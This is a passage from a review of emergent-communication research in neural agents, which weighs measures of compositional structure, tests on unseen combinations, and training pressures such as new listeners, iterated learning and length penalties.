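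Nearly all the measures separated the trivially compositional code from the holistic and random ones. Most gave low scores to several of the six complicated codes, although some handled simple cases, including a mild form of negation in which *!* applied only to the shape. In the four-object world, the message for the red circle would then be *a!d*. Topographic similarity would stay at 1, but context independence would fall to 0.88, because *d* would appear in every message and no longer indicate a square.

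Only one measure, tree reconstruction error, gave high scores to all six. To calculate it, a program assigns a list of numbers to each colour and each shape and combines the lists by a fixed type of rule. It then adjusts the numbers until the results match the messages as closely as possible. The remaining error measures how far the code departs from any rule of that type.

The measure's result depends heavily on the choice of rule. Korbak and colleagues used a linear rule. When they replaced it with a small neural network, the network could fit even the random and holistic codes, so these seemed compositional too. The measure also requires the experimenter to know in advance which concepts make up each object and how they combine.

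### Whose attributes?

All of these formulas compare the messages with attributes the researcher chose. Suppose the four objects are sweets, and the red circle and the blue square are edible while the other two are poisonous. In the holistic code, *a* then means edible, *b* means poisonous, *c* means circle and *d* means square. When measured against edibility and shape, the code is perfectly compositional, with a topographic similarity of 1.

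Agents that learn from images may well use their own categories. Keresztury and Bruni (2020) looked for signs of this in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*. Their images contained up to five characters, such as letters, in various positions. The target kept the spatial relations of the image that the speaker saw, and each of the two distractors broke at least one of them. The agents chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Keresztury and Bruni then trained a classifier to identify the characters in the image from the messages, and it failed.

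Keresztury and Bruni conclude that the agents must have communicated about lower-level properties of the images. This is plausible, but the classifier's failure is weak evidence for it, because a more powerful classifier might have succeeded. Naming the characters also would not have helped the listener if the distractors contained the same characters in a different arrangement. People would solve this task by describing the letters, but the result does show that agents can succeed with messages that the classifier cannot identify as descriptions of letters.

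### The test on held-out combinations

Without analyzing the messages, researchers can test the agents on combinations held out of training, as Choi and colleagues did with the blue box. Both agents have seen each attribute value before, but never the two together.

Chaabouni and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, using a reconstruction game so that the choice of distractors could not affect the code. Objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. In every setting, the agents trained on 90% of the combinations and were tested on the other 10%. The researchers analysed only pairs of agents that were more than 99.9% accurate on the training objects.

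The agents mostly failed on new combinations in small worlds and were almost always right in the largest ones. The correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. To test whether larger worlds helped only by providing more training examples, the researchers fixed the number of objects at 10,000 and varied the number of values.

| Values per attribute | Share of possible objects in the data | Average training partners per value | Accuracy on new combinations |
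|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 51% | about 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

So the agents need to see each value combined with many others. If blue appears with 90 shapes, a network is more likely to treat it as separate from any particular shape. Failures in tiny worlds, such as the four-object example, are therefore weak evidence of what networks can do.

### Codes that work without visible structure

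Chaabouni and colleagues then checked whether more structured codes worked better on new combinations. They tested 141 settings separately, and only 4 showed a significant correlation between accuracy and any of the three measures (topographic similarity and the two kinds of disentanglement), which is not far above what chance would produce. But most settings had ten runs or fewer, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

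Individual codes provide clearer evidence. In one of the large worlds, with two attributes of 100 values and three-symbol messages, many pairs of agents got more than 98% of new combinations right. The codes of these pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity. Some of these agents therefore described new objects reliably with messages in which the researchers found almost no structure.

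One code with a positional disentanglement of 0.70 was partly structured. Its second symbol mainly encoded the second attribute, and its third symbol mainly encoded the first. With only the third symbol kept in place and the other two shuffled between messages, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. With only the second symbol in place, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless on its own, but it resolved the remaining ambiguities, so the listener identified the first attribute every time when the first and third symbols were both in place. A code with a positional disentanglement of only 0.05 was just as accurate on new objects, but when any one of its symbols was shuffled, the listener got both attributes right less than 10% of the time.

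Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that structure is unnecessary for generalisation but that the strictest kind, positional disentanglement, is sufficient. They base the second claim on the finding that 90% of codes scoring above 0.5 on positional disentanglement were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Only 50% of codes scoring above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement were that accurate, and 11% of those scoring above 0.5 on topographic similarity.

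"Sufficient" is too strong a word for a rule that fails in one case out of ten. These percentages also combine worlds of every size, and size alone had a large effect on accuracy. If codes with high topographic similarity were common in small worlds, where hardly any pair generalised, that could explain much of the 11%. Larger worlds might likewise explain some of the 90% for high positional disentanglement.

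Structure did clearly help new listeners. The researchers kept the speaker fixed and trained a new listener on its code, so the new listener, unlike the original one, had to learn the code as it stood. In the same large world, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how quickly a new listener of the original type learned the code, and at 0.80 with the listener's accuracy on new combinations. The correlations were lower but still positive for a smaller listener and for one with a different architecture.

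### Structure has to fit the task

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote the codes themselves instead of having a speaker learn them. Objects had two attributes, each with 31 numbered values. In the compositional code, the first symbol gave the first value and the second symbol gave the second. In the entangled code, the first symbol gave the difference between the values and the second gave their sum, wrapping around when the result fell outside the range. The object (5, 3), for example, was "5 3" in the compositional code and "2 8" in the entangled one. Neither symbol alone in the entangled code gives any information about either attribute, so the code's positional disentanglement is 0.

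Both codes gave each of the 961 objects its own message. The listeners trained on four fifths of the objects and had to report the two values, their difference and sum, or another mixture of the two.

| What the listener had to report | Code | Passes through the training data before it made no errors | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two values | Compositional | 5.3 | 97% |
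| The two values | Entangled | 20.1 | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | Compositional | 20.1 | 6% |
| Their difference and sum | Entangled | 5.5 | 97% |
| Another mixture | Compositional | 30.0 | 0% |
| Another mixture | Entangled | 26.6 | 0% |

These figures are for one type of recurrent network, and a second type showed the same pattern. A listener did well if each symbol supplied one of the answers it had to give. The results match the example of the poisonous sweets, where a code that is useful for reporting colour may be poor for reporting what is safe to eat.

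Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for the properties they want, such as fast learning. But their title overstates their results. When the listener had to report the attributes, as in the usual reconstruction game, the compositional code did far better than the entangled one. Yet Chaabouni and colleagues' agents succeeded at the same kind of task with unstructured codes. A speaker and listener that learn together may find entangled codes that suit their networks, whereas listeners given the handwritten entangled code had to learn modular arithmetic from examples.

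Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that one can invent tasks in which structure doesn't help, but reply that in ordinary life the same factors matter again and again. Many languages have a word for water but no word for "water and the wind is blowing", because the first is useful in more situations.

### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina also argue that holding out a random 10% of combinations makes the test too easy. An agent that has seen blue with 90 shapes needs to generalize very little to handle a 91st. People can often use a new word correctly after hearing it once or twice, and structure should help most when examples are that few.

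They therefore used the same large world of 100 by 100 values but included the value 0 in only three training examples, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used the other 196 objects that include a 0, and an ordinary test used a random 10% of the objects without one. The researchers compared the standard recurrent networks from the 2020 experiments with networks that use a modified form of attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of an input than to others. The table gives averages over 20 runs of each design.

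| | Standard networks | Networks with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy, hard test | 0% | 42% |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The two designs looked similar on the ordinary test, but the hard test separated them completely. Every run that did well on the hard test had a code with high positional disentanglement, high topographic similarity, or both. But many runs with fairly structured codes still failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues had found.

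When the listener failed, it usually got the other value right but replaced 0 with a wrong value, always the same one for a given position. Runs therefore tended to fall into three groups, with accuracy near 0%, near 50% or near 100%, depending on whether the agents had learned 0 in neither position, one or both. The unsuccessful pairs apparently had a workable system for combining words but were missing a word.

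A further experiment shows that the listener matters as well as the code, because even a perfectly regular code doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the general rule. The researchers wrote such a code and trained each network on it by itself. The listener with attention got 100% on the hard test. The standard listener averaged 44%, and 81% when they reduced its size.

The evidence that structure is necessary is weaker. All the successful runs used the networks with attention, so that design may have produced both the structured codes and the success, without one causing the other. Auersperger and Pecina also measured structure on the messages for the hard test itself, which makes a link between structure and success less surprising. And the networks that failed scored higher on the measure of whether symbols keep the same meaning in every position.

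### Is structure necessary or sufficient?

Visible structure is not necessary when the agents have practised each value in combination with many others, because codes with almost no measurable structure have reached more than 98% accuracy. Structure might be necessary when a value is rare, but the evidence for this comes from one experiment with 40 runs. A new listener learning an established code usually benefits from structure if it matches what the listener has to report.

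Structure is not enough for success on new combinations either, because the listener must also have learned the code as a set of rules, and the speaker must have a word for each part. Failure on new combinations is therefore poor evidence that a code is unstructured, and success is poor evidence of structure, at least of any kind that the current formulas detect.

### What researchers use and what the survey recommends

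Bailey and colleagues recorded how 35 studies assessed compositionality. Of these, 26 used topographic similarity, 26 used tests on new combinations, and 20 inspected the messages visually. Only 12 used any other method, and most studies used more than one method. Peters and colleagues list comparing results across studies as one of the field's open problems.

Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field settle on topographic similarity and tests on new combinations, mainly because these are the only two methods that anyone has applied without a complete list of attributes. Researchers will have such a list less often as they move to photographs. For photographs, researchers measure the distance between the outputs of an image-recognition network instead of counting differing attributes. Bailey and colleagues would rather use the agents' own internal representations, which drift away from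 the original input during training.

They also want to expand topographic similarity into a family of measures with different ways of comparing messages. This would solve some of the problems above. If the program compared messages as unordered sets of symbols, the code with one reversed message would score 1 instead of 0.5. This comparison wouldn't help with two words for red, or with a negation that reverses everything after it.

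The recommendation is sensible as a common standard, but the two methods measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Topographic similarity depends only on the speaker's messages, while the test on new combinations involves both agents. In the 2022 experiments with photographs, their results did not correlate.

### Testing a code on a language model

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, take another approach. They ask whether a code is useful as practice material for learning a human language. If it resembles human language, a language model that has trained on it should have a head start. Their benchmark works as follows:

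1. A small language model with about 65 million parameters learns to predict the next symbol in 15 million symbols of the agents' messages.
2. The program resets the layers that connect the model to its vocabulary, so that no knowledge of individual symbols carries over.
3. The model trains on a small amount of text (2 million tokens) in a human language.
4. The program measures how well the model predicts other text in that language. It uses cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow.
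5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for ten languages, from Basque to Urdu, and averages the results.

The benchmark ranked the practice material in roughly the expected order: human languages first, then the agents' codes and artificial strings of nested brackets, then no practice at all, and random symbols last. Scores ranged only from about 5.2 to 5.5, with lower being better. The best of the agents' codes came from a plain referential game with 12 attributes, 100 symbols and long messages, ahead of codes from games with photographs or abstract concepts. The scores also largely agreed with how well models translated from English to French after similar practice, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.84.

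This test needs no list of attributes, so it works for any code, but it doesn't account for what the messages mean. If the four objects come up equally often, the compositional and holistic codes both produce *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd* equally often. The language model is trained on the same text in both cases, so XferBench cannot distinguish the codes.

A perfectly compositional code could even do badly. Boldt and Mortensen point out that if all attribute values are equally common, such a code uses all its symbols equally often, as the random text did. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. If the values are also independent of each other, the symbol for the colour doesn't help predict the symbol for the shape, and a language model has little to learn from the text.

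In a 2025 follow-up, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen adjusted a referential game so that its codes would score as high as possible on the benchmark. In more than a thousand trials, a search program varied the number of attributes, distractors and symbols, among other settings. The best codes scored higher than Hindi and all earlier codes from agents. Boldt and Mortensen caution that Hindi scores unusually badly, and that the codes remain well behind the other human languages they tested.

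The search favoured much larger games than usual. The best agents had around 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them, whereas only one of eight systems in an earlier collection used more than 70. Lower benchmark scores are better, and codes with a more varied mix of symbols tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.57), as did those that won more rounds (−0.40). But when the search optimised for variety alone, the codes did significantly worse than those chosen for their benchmark score. Even the best codes lacked the human pattern of a few very common words and many rare ones. They are the "most human-like" only in how well they prepare a small language model for human text.

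### What a high score supports

All these scores except the test on new combinations would be the same if the listener ignored the speaker, so experimenters need separate checks that the messages affect what the listener does. A speaker can also score high without describing the whole object. For example, a speaker that names only the colour and ends every message with the same symbol gets the maximum score for positional disentanglement, because the formula leaves out positions that never vary.

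| Measure | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | Objects that share the listed attributes tend to have similar messages | Whether individual symbols have constant meanings |
| Positional disentanglement | Each position that varies mostly concerns one attribute | Whether the message covers every attribute |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | How often each symbol occurs depends mostly on one attribute | Whether order also carries meaning |
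| Context independence | Each value has its own symbol, and the symbol rarely appears without it | How the symbols combine |
| Tree reconstruction error (a low error is good) | A rule of the chosen type can build the messages from parts | Whether the listener interprets them by such a rule |
| Accuracy on held-out combinations | This pair of agents can handle new pairings of familiar values | How the code does it, and whether rare values would work |
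| XferBench (a low score is good) | Practice on the messages helps a small language model learn human text | What the messages mean, or whether they mean anything |

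## What pushes a code towards the structure of human language

Agents can win a referential game with a holistic code, so researchers who want a compositional one have to add something that favours it. Several groups had recently reported that agents were inventing codes people could interpret when Kottur, Moura and colleagues published *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). Kottur and colleagues found that their own agents did so only after the team reduced both the number of symbols and one agent's memory.

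### A game of questions and answers

The game has 64 objects, which vary in shape, colour and style (such as dashed or solid), and each of these attributes has four possible values. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, can't see it but has a task that the answerer doesn't know, such as finding out the object's shape and colour. Messages therefore have to go in both directions. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values the task asks for.

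Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on four fifths of the objects. In all three versions of the game, the agents ended with perfect scores on those objects, but their scores on the other objects differed widely between versions.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right on unseen objects | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
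| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 74.4% | 94.9% |

For comparison, a questioner that picked the right two attributes but guessed their values would get both values right about 6% of the time and at least one right about 44% of the time.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle. The questioner only had to look up the two values it needed. This code was no help with new objects.

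The questioner conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, which left the answerer only 16 pairs of values to tell apart. The answerer identified the pair with its two replies taken together, and what a reply meant depended on the task and on the reply before it. The agents settled on this code even though the answerer had twelve symbols, enough to give each value its own word.

In the last version, the answerer had only four symbols and could not remember the first round during the second. The questioner now asked about one attribute at a time, using X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. A reply of 1 to X always meant blue. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong answers to the right questions.

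These restrictions leave the agents very little choice of code. Suppose the questioner always asks the same two questions when it needs a given pair of attributes, such as shape and colour. Each reply is one of four symbols, so two replies give 16 combinations, one for each pair of values, and cannot also carry information about style. The questioner therefore needs a different pair of questions for each pair of attributes. With only three questions, each question has to serve for two pairs. If a question serves for both shape and colour and for shape and style, the reply can depend only on shape. Under this assumption, only a compositional code works for all 64 objects. The experiment shows that agents can find such a code when almost no other code would work, which is weaker evidence than if they had preferred it to workable alternatives.

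The test was also small, with only 78 games. It used about 13 objects (one fifth of 64), with six tasks each because the order of the attributes counts. The three scores in the table correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers.

### Limits on the channel and the network

A small vocabulary encourages structure because the agents have to reuse the same symbols for many meanings. Bailey and colleagues call this productivity pressure and conclude from their survey that it is clearly necessary for a compositional code.

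The size of the networks could also matter. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) starts from the trade-off mentioned earlier. A holistic code can fit through a narrower channel than a compositional one, but it requires the agents to store more. A narrow channel should therefore favour a holistic code, and a small memory should favour a compositional one.

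Resnick and colleagues tested this in a reconstruction game with a million objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 binary digits. Twenty digits are enough to give every object its own message, and 24 are enough to reserve four digits for each attribute. They also varied the size of the networks, from about 70,000 to 1.5 million parameters.

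No network succeeded with 20 digits or fewer. The smallest successful networks needed a channel wide enough for a compositional code. Larger ones also succeeded with slightly fewer digits, which requires the attributes to share digits. With 24 digits, even fairly small networks reached a perfectly compositional code in their best runs.

The researchers had also expected an upper limit, because a network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, but they did not find one. In one run, a network with 971,400 parameters got every training object right and every validation object wrong, but such cases were rare. Resnick and colleagues suggest that their networks may still have been too small to memorise everything, or that this type of network tends to produce compositional codes. Bailey and colleagues take the result as a sign that a structured code is sometimes easier for a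 network to learn than a list. Whichever explanation is right, shrinking the network is not a dependable way to get structure.

Limits on the channel can also do harm. Bailey and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite results. Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded agents for using a small set of symbols, and the agents' codes became more compositional. Luna and colleagues penalised long messages as well as varied symbols, and their agents got worse at describing new combinations. Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference to the length penalty. A third study in their survey fits this explanation. It found that longer messages help structure and larger vocabularies generally hurt it, so agents apparently need few symbols but messages long enough to combine them.

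### New listeners

A code that two agents have built up over thousands of rounds only has to suit those two. But if the speaker keeps meeting untrained listeners, a code that is quick to learn has an advantage. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, began by checking that structure makes a code quicker to learn. They wrote one compositional code for 32 coloured shapes and made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects. New listeners learned the compositional code much faster than the shuffled ones.

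Li and Bowling then let speakers develop their own codes over 300,000 training updates. Some speakers kept the same listener throughout, while others got a new, untrained listener every 6,000 updates, 50 in all. Both groups ended at about 97% success. Average topographic similarity rose to 0.59 for the speakers whose listeners were replaced. It fell to 0.51 for those that kept the same listener, and their codes became harder to teach as training went on.

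Li and Bowling repeated each condition 1,000 times, so the difference is reliable, but it is modest. Individual runs varied widely. One speaker with changing listeners reached 0.97, with a separate symbol for each colour and an almost perfectly regular set of symbols for the shapes. The best speaker with a permanent listener reached 0.83 and used the same message for a green triangle and a pink one.

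In Li and Bowling's experiments, having a group of listeners at different stages of learning did not strengthen the effect. They replaced listeners one at a time in groups of two and ten, and topographic similarity reached only 0.57 with two listeners and about 0.56 with ten. When they replaced all the listeners at once, it rose to 0.59 again, whatever the size of the group.

The reason seems to be that a lone new listener pushes the speaker to experiment. Success falls to 20%, the chance level with five candidates. The speaker's reward shrinks, so the entropy bonus, which encourages varied messages, has more influence. The speaker may then replace part of its old code with something the new listener learns more easily. If nine experienced listeners remain, success falls only to about 82%, and the speaker has little reason to change. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, the speaker explored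 too little for the new listeners to make a visible difference.

This explanation is compatible with the finding, described earlier, that fresh listeners help because they have not yet overfitted to the training examples.

### Generations of learners

In Li and Bowling's experiment, one speaker keeps its code throughout, whereas human languages also have to pass from speaker to speaker. The linguist Simon Kirby modelled this as iterated learning, which *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises. A teacher passes a language to a student, the student becomes the next teacher, and so on. In 2001, Kirby simulated such a chain with agents that learned grammatical rules, and their initially random language became more and more compositional. In 2008, Kirby and others found the same process in people, who each learned an artificial language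 and passed it on to the next participant.

A bottleneck pushes a code towards compositional structure, because each learner encounters only part of the language and has to work out the rest. If a learner never hears the message for the blue square, a holistic message is lost, but a learner who has picked up the rule can reconstruct a compositional one. Messages that follow a rule therefore survive, while the others keep changing until they happen to follow one too.

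Ren and colleagues, who include Kirby, adapted the idea to neural agents in a referential game with 64 objects. Each generation goes through the same cycle:

1. The program creates a new speaker and a new listener with random weights.
2. The speaker learns to reproduce messages recorded from the previous speaker, and the listener then learns by playing with this speaker.
3. The two agents play the game together and both continue to learn, which removes ambiguous messages.
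4. The program records the speaker's messages for the next generation.

The bottleneck here is a limit on time. Ren and colleagues noticed that a speaker learning an unstructured code at one stage produces messages that are more regular than the examples it learns from. With more practice it learns the exceptions too, and the extra regularity disappears. If the lesson ends early, the next generation inherits the more regular version. The table shows the results over 80 generations for different lesson lengths.

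| Rounds of learning from the previous speaker | Topographic similarity, last ten generations | Success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 1,500 | 0.94 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 95% |

A very short lesson passes on almost nothing, and a long one passes on the irregularities as well.

Replacing agents in generations also improved performance on objects held out of training. The next table compares replacement schemes. Under all of them, the agents reached at least 94% success on the training objects.

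| Agents replaced in each generation | 8 objects held out | 16 held out | 32 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Listener | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Speaker | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 76% | 56% |

Replacing only the listener, as Li and Bowling did, made almost no difference to success on new objects. Most of the gain required a new speaker, which suggests that it comes more from the speaker's brief lesson than from the listener being untrained.

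Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success on new objects, whereas the large study of reconstruction games described earlier found hardly any connection. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because Ren and colleagues varied their codes by changing the length of the lessons, which could affect structure and success separately. Bailey and colleagues mention another experiment with generations, on images, in which structure increased, sometimes alongside lower success on new objects.

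Iterated learning can only amplify a preference that the learners already have. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents described how many objects of two kinds they saw. Over the generations, compositional codes became dominant when the input was an image or a list with a separate part for each kind. They did not develop when the same numbers came in a third format, which the paper calls a "bag", apparently because compositional codes were no easier for the networks to learn in that condition.

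### Larger communities

Adding agents to a community mainly affects whether they share a code. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes an experiment in which two agents tended to use different symbols depending on who was speaking. Adding a third agent was enough to make them converge on a shared code. When two communities of similar size came into contact, they developed a mixed code that was simpler than either original, much as speakers of different languages have created pidgins and creoles.

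A shared code can still be holistic. In Li and Bowling's experiments, larger groups of permanent listeners led to slightly more structure, but replacing all the listeners had a much larger effect, so turnover seems to matter more than group size. Bailey and colleagues review two further studies in which untrained agents replaced experienced ones from time to time. Both studies report more compositional codes. One used Kottur and colleagues' game of questions. In the other, replacing the worst agents with altered copies of the best ones worked better than replacing agents at random.

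### Teaching the parts first

All of these methods leave the agents to discover that colour and shape are separate things. *CTD* ("composition through decomposition"; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) divides the job into two steps.

In the first step, the speaker describes several targets that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It turns each picture into a vector and averages the vectors, which preserves the blue and blurs the shape. It then finds the closest match in a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as its words and that training gradually adjusts. In the second step, the speaker must combine words from the same codebook to describe objects with several attributes.

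Carmeli and colleagues tested the agents on combinations that had not appeared in training. The table shows the agents' accuracy in finding the targets after one or both steps.

| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Images of two handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
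| QR codes for lists of attributes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

For the coloured shapes, each of the 17 concepts ended up with exactly one word. The middle column is perhaps the most striking, because those agents had only practised describing single concepts, such as "blue" or "triangle", before they described a blue triangle.

The method depends on showing the speaker several targets at once. With a single target in the first step, the structure of the code dropped to almost random levels, presumably because the speaker could not tell which property of a blue circle mattered. The QR codes serve as a control because their patterns do not divide into visible parts that match the attributes. With these images, the first step did not help. Without it, the agents still identified 98% of the new combinations, using a code with hardly any measurable structure.

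These results are much better than agents usually get from images, although the results on photographs were less clear. But the agents had far more help. The experimenters chose the concepts and grouped the targets accordingly. They also gave the agents as many words as there were concepts and set the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to express. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a basic set of concepts, and leave it to future work to have the speaker find one by itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to teach a network to combine concepts than of where the concepts come from.

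### Frequent words and short words

Besides structure, a code can resemble a human language in its economy. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) confirms the pattern for the duration of spoken words in 46 languages from 14 families, and describes it as one of the best candidates for a universal of language.

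In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether neural agents develop the same pattern. The speaker had to communicate one of 1,000 inputs, whose frequencies were as uneven as those of words. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often. The speaker could end its message at any point, up to 30 symbols in the main experiments.

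In human languages, more frequent words tend to be shorter, but the agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, often the full 30 symbols. Nearly all their messages were long. With an alphabet of five symbols, one of which ends the message, an ideal code for 1,000 inputs would need no message longer than six symbols.

To find out why trained agents preferred long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at agents before training. Untrained speakers had no such preference. Their messages resembled random typing, and when each input had to have its own message, their codes even followed Zipf's law as long as the alphabet was small. The preference came from the listener, which could tell long messages apart more easily, and nothing penalized the speaker for using extra symbols. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the agents' codes began to follow Zipf's law.

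In 2020, Rita and others used a "lazy" speaker, which was penalised for long messages, and an "impatient" listener, which tried to identify the input before the message had ended. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review by Galke and Raviv that compares agents' codes with human languages, reports that biases modelled on how people speak and listen restored the human pattern in which more frequent words tend to be shorter.

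These experiments support the idea that Zipf's law comes from saving effort. Finding the law in a language doesn't prove this, because, as Chaabouni and colleagues note, some kinds of random typing also produce it. The 2023 study of word lengths answers this objection in another way, by showing that words are shorter than a random baseline predicts.

However, making messages as brief as human ones may make a code's structure less like that of human language. The penalty that made Luna and colleagues' agents worse at describing new combinations was partly on message length, and Bailey and colleagues warn that measures to shorten messages to human length could suppress compositional codes.

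### Naming colours

Colour words show a different kind of economy. Human languages differ in how many they have, but they tend to be about as accurate as their complexity allows. With a single word for all colours, a language would be very simple but the listener couldn't tell which colour was meant, while a word for every shade would make it very accurate but very hard to learn.

Chaabouni and others reported in 2021 that neural agents come close to the same optimum. Their agents played a game in which the listener had to tell colours apart, and the resulting codes traded off complexity against accuracy much as human languages do. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* also reports that agents, like people, tend to divide up meanings in ways that keep complexity low.

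Agents use few colour words but long messages because longer messages make the listener's job easier, while extra distinctions bring no reward once the listener can find the target. The agents in the earlier image games with two candidates also made few distinctions. The resemblance to human colour naming therefore doesn't require a human-like bias towards simplicity, though it does depend on how finely the game requires the agents to distinguish colours.

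### From simulations to human evolution

An experiment of this kind can show that a pressure is enough to produce some feature of language in a particular kind of network, but not that the same pressure produced the feature in our ancestors. Several quite different changes have made agents' codes more compositional, including erasing memory, introducing new listeners, teaching in a series of short lessons and penalizing large weights in the listener. If any one of these changes can have this effect, the success of one is weak evidence that it was the one that shaped human language.

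Some of these changes are also poor models of anything that happened to people. An answerer that forgets the first half of a conversation before the second half begins has no obvious human counterpart. New listeners resemble children, but children join a community a few at a time, among many people who already know the language. Li and Bowling found the weakest effect under this arrangement and the strongest when they replaced all the listeners at once.

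Iterated learning has better support, because Kirby and others also observed it in people. But the participants already spoke a human language and may have brought a preference for structured languages to the experiment. If so, the experiment shows how that preference spreads but not how it originated. The neural version avoids this problem because the networks start without a language, but Ren and colleagues had to show separately that their networks learn structured codes faster. Their work does not establish whether early humans learned structured codes faster for the same reason.

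The case for saving effort as the source of short words is the strongest of these, since it doesn't rest on simulation alone. Agents develop the pattern only when longer messages are penalized. Chaabouni and colleagues point to a similar result in an experiment with people, who preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort. The pattern is also present in nearly every human language examined. In their review, Galke and Raviv treat the initial absence of Zipf's law in agents as perhaps the clearest mismatch between their codes and human languages. Such a mismatch is useful for studying language evolution because it suggests which human limitation the agents were missing.

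No comparable body of evidence exists for compositional structure. Most experiments use small networks and a few dozen or a few hundred objects. Bailey and colleagues repeat a warning that methods that improve structure in toy problems may fail or even backfire in more realistic ones.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that compositionality is the wrong target for research on the origin of language, and therefore also for work on neural agents guided by that research. If language evolved gradually, simpler forms of its distinctive features should have come first, and LaCroix argues that compositionality fits badly into such a gradual process. LaCroix proposes studying reflexivity instead, the ability to use communication to talk about communication. There are still practical reasons to want a compositional code, such as describing new objects or teaching new listeners. But the argument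 affects what researchers can infer about human history from the experiments, because an agent that learns to combine a word for blue with a word for square may be repeating a late step in the evolution of language, or one that our ancestors never took in that form.

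## The objection that the listener never changes the world

In nearly all the games described so far, the listener picks an object, rebuilds it or names its properties, and the round ends with the objects unchanged. Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020), in *Infinite use of finite means*, objected that this restricts what agents have reason to communicate. They wrote that research on compositional codes had kept to simple referential games, in which a speaker reports an object's shape and colour to a stationary listener. These games, they said, "do not involve world state manipulation" and generally use elementary inputs with few attributes. Hazra and Dixit (2021), in *gComm*, made the same objection in nearly the same words about most existing work on emergent communication.

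### Is the description accurate?

Hazra and colleagues gave two examples in 2020. Li and Bowling's experiment with new listeners, which uses 32 coloured shapes, fits the description exactly because the listener picks one of five candidates. Kottur and colleagues' game of questions fits less well, because the questioner also sends messages and has no candidates to choose from, but neither agent changes the object.

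The two examples that Hazra and Dixit added are worse. Havrylov and Titov used photographs, which are not an elementary input. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Havrylov and Titov's agents called a pizza "5261 2250 5211", where the first number meant food, the second baked food and the third pizza. Cao and others studied negotiation between self-interested agents over several turns, so their agents were not classifying objects.

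Listeners that act on their world were not new either. In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018), Bogin, Geva and Berant had already made much the same complaint and built a grid world in which the listener collects, paints and carries blocks. Mordatch and Abbeel had published a game with moving agents in 2017. Hazra and colleagues cite that game, but only for its penalty on large vocabularies, and they don't cite the 2018 paper.

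Still, the complaint about stationary listeners applies to most research on compositional codes. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 19 use ordinary referential games, 2 use referential games with several exchanges, 9 use reconstruction games, and 1 uses both referential and reconstruction games. Only 3 use an interactive environment, and one of those is by Hazra, Dixit and Sen themselves. The other two are by Mordatch and Abbeel and by Bogin and colleagues.

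The count is weaker evidence about emergent communication as a whole, because the survey focuses on compositional codes. Agents move around in 7 of the 13 models that Zubek and colleagues compare, several of which come from robotics. They chose these models for their variety, so this share isn't representative either.

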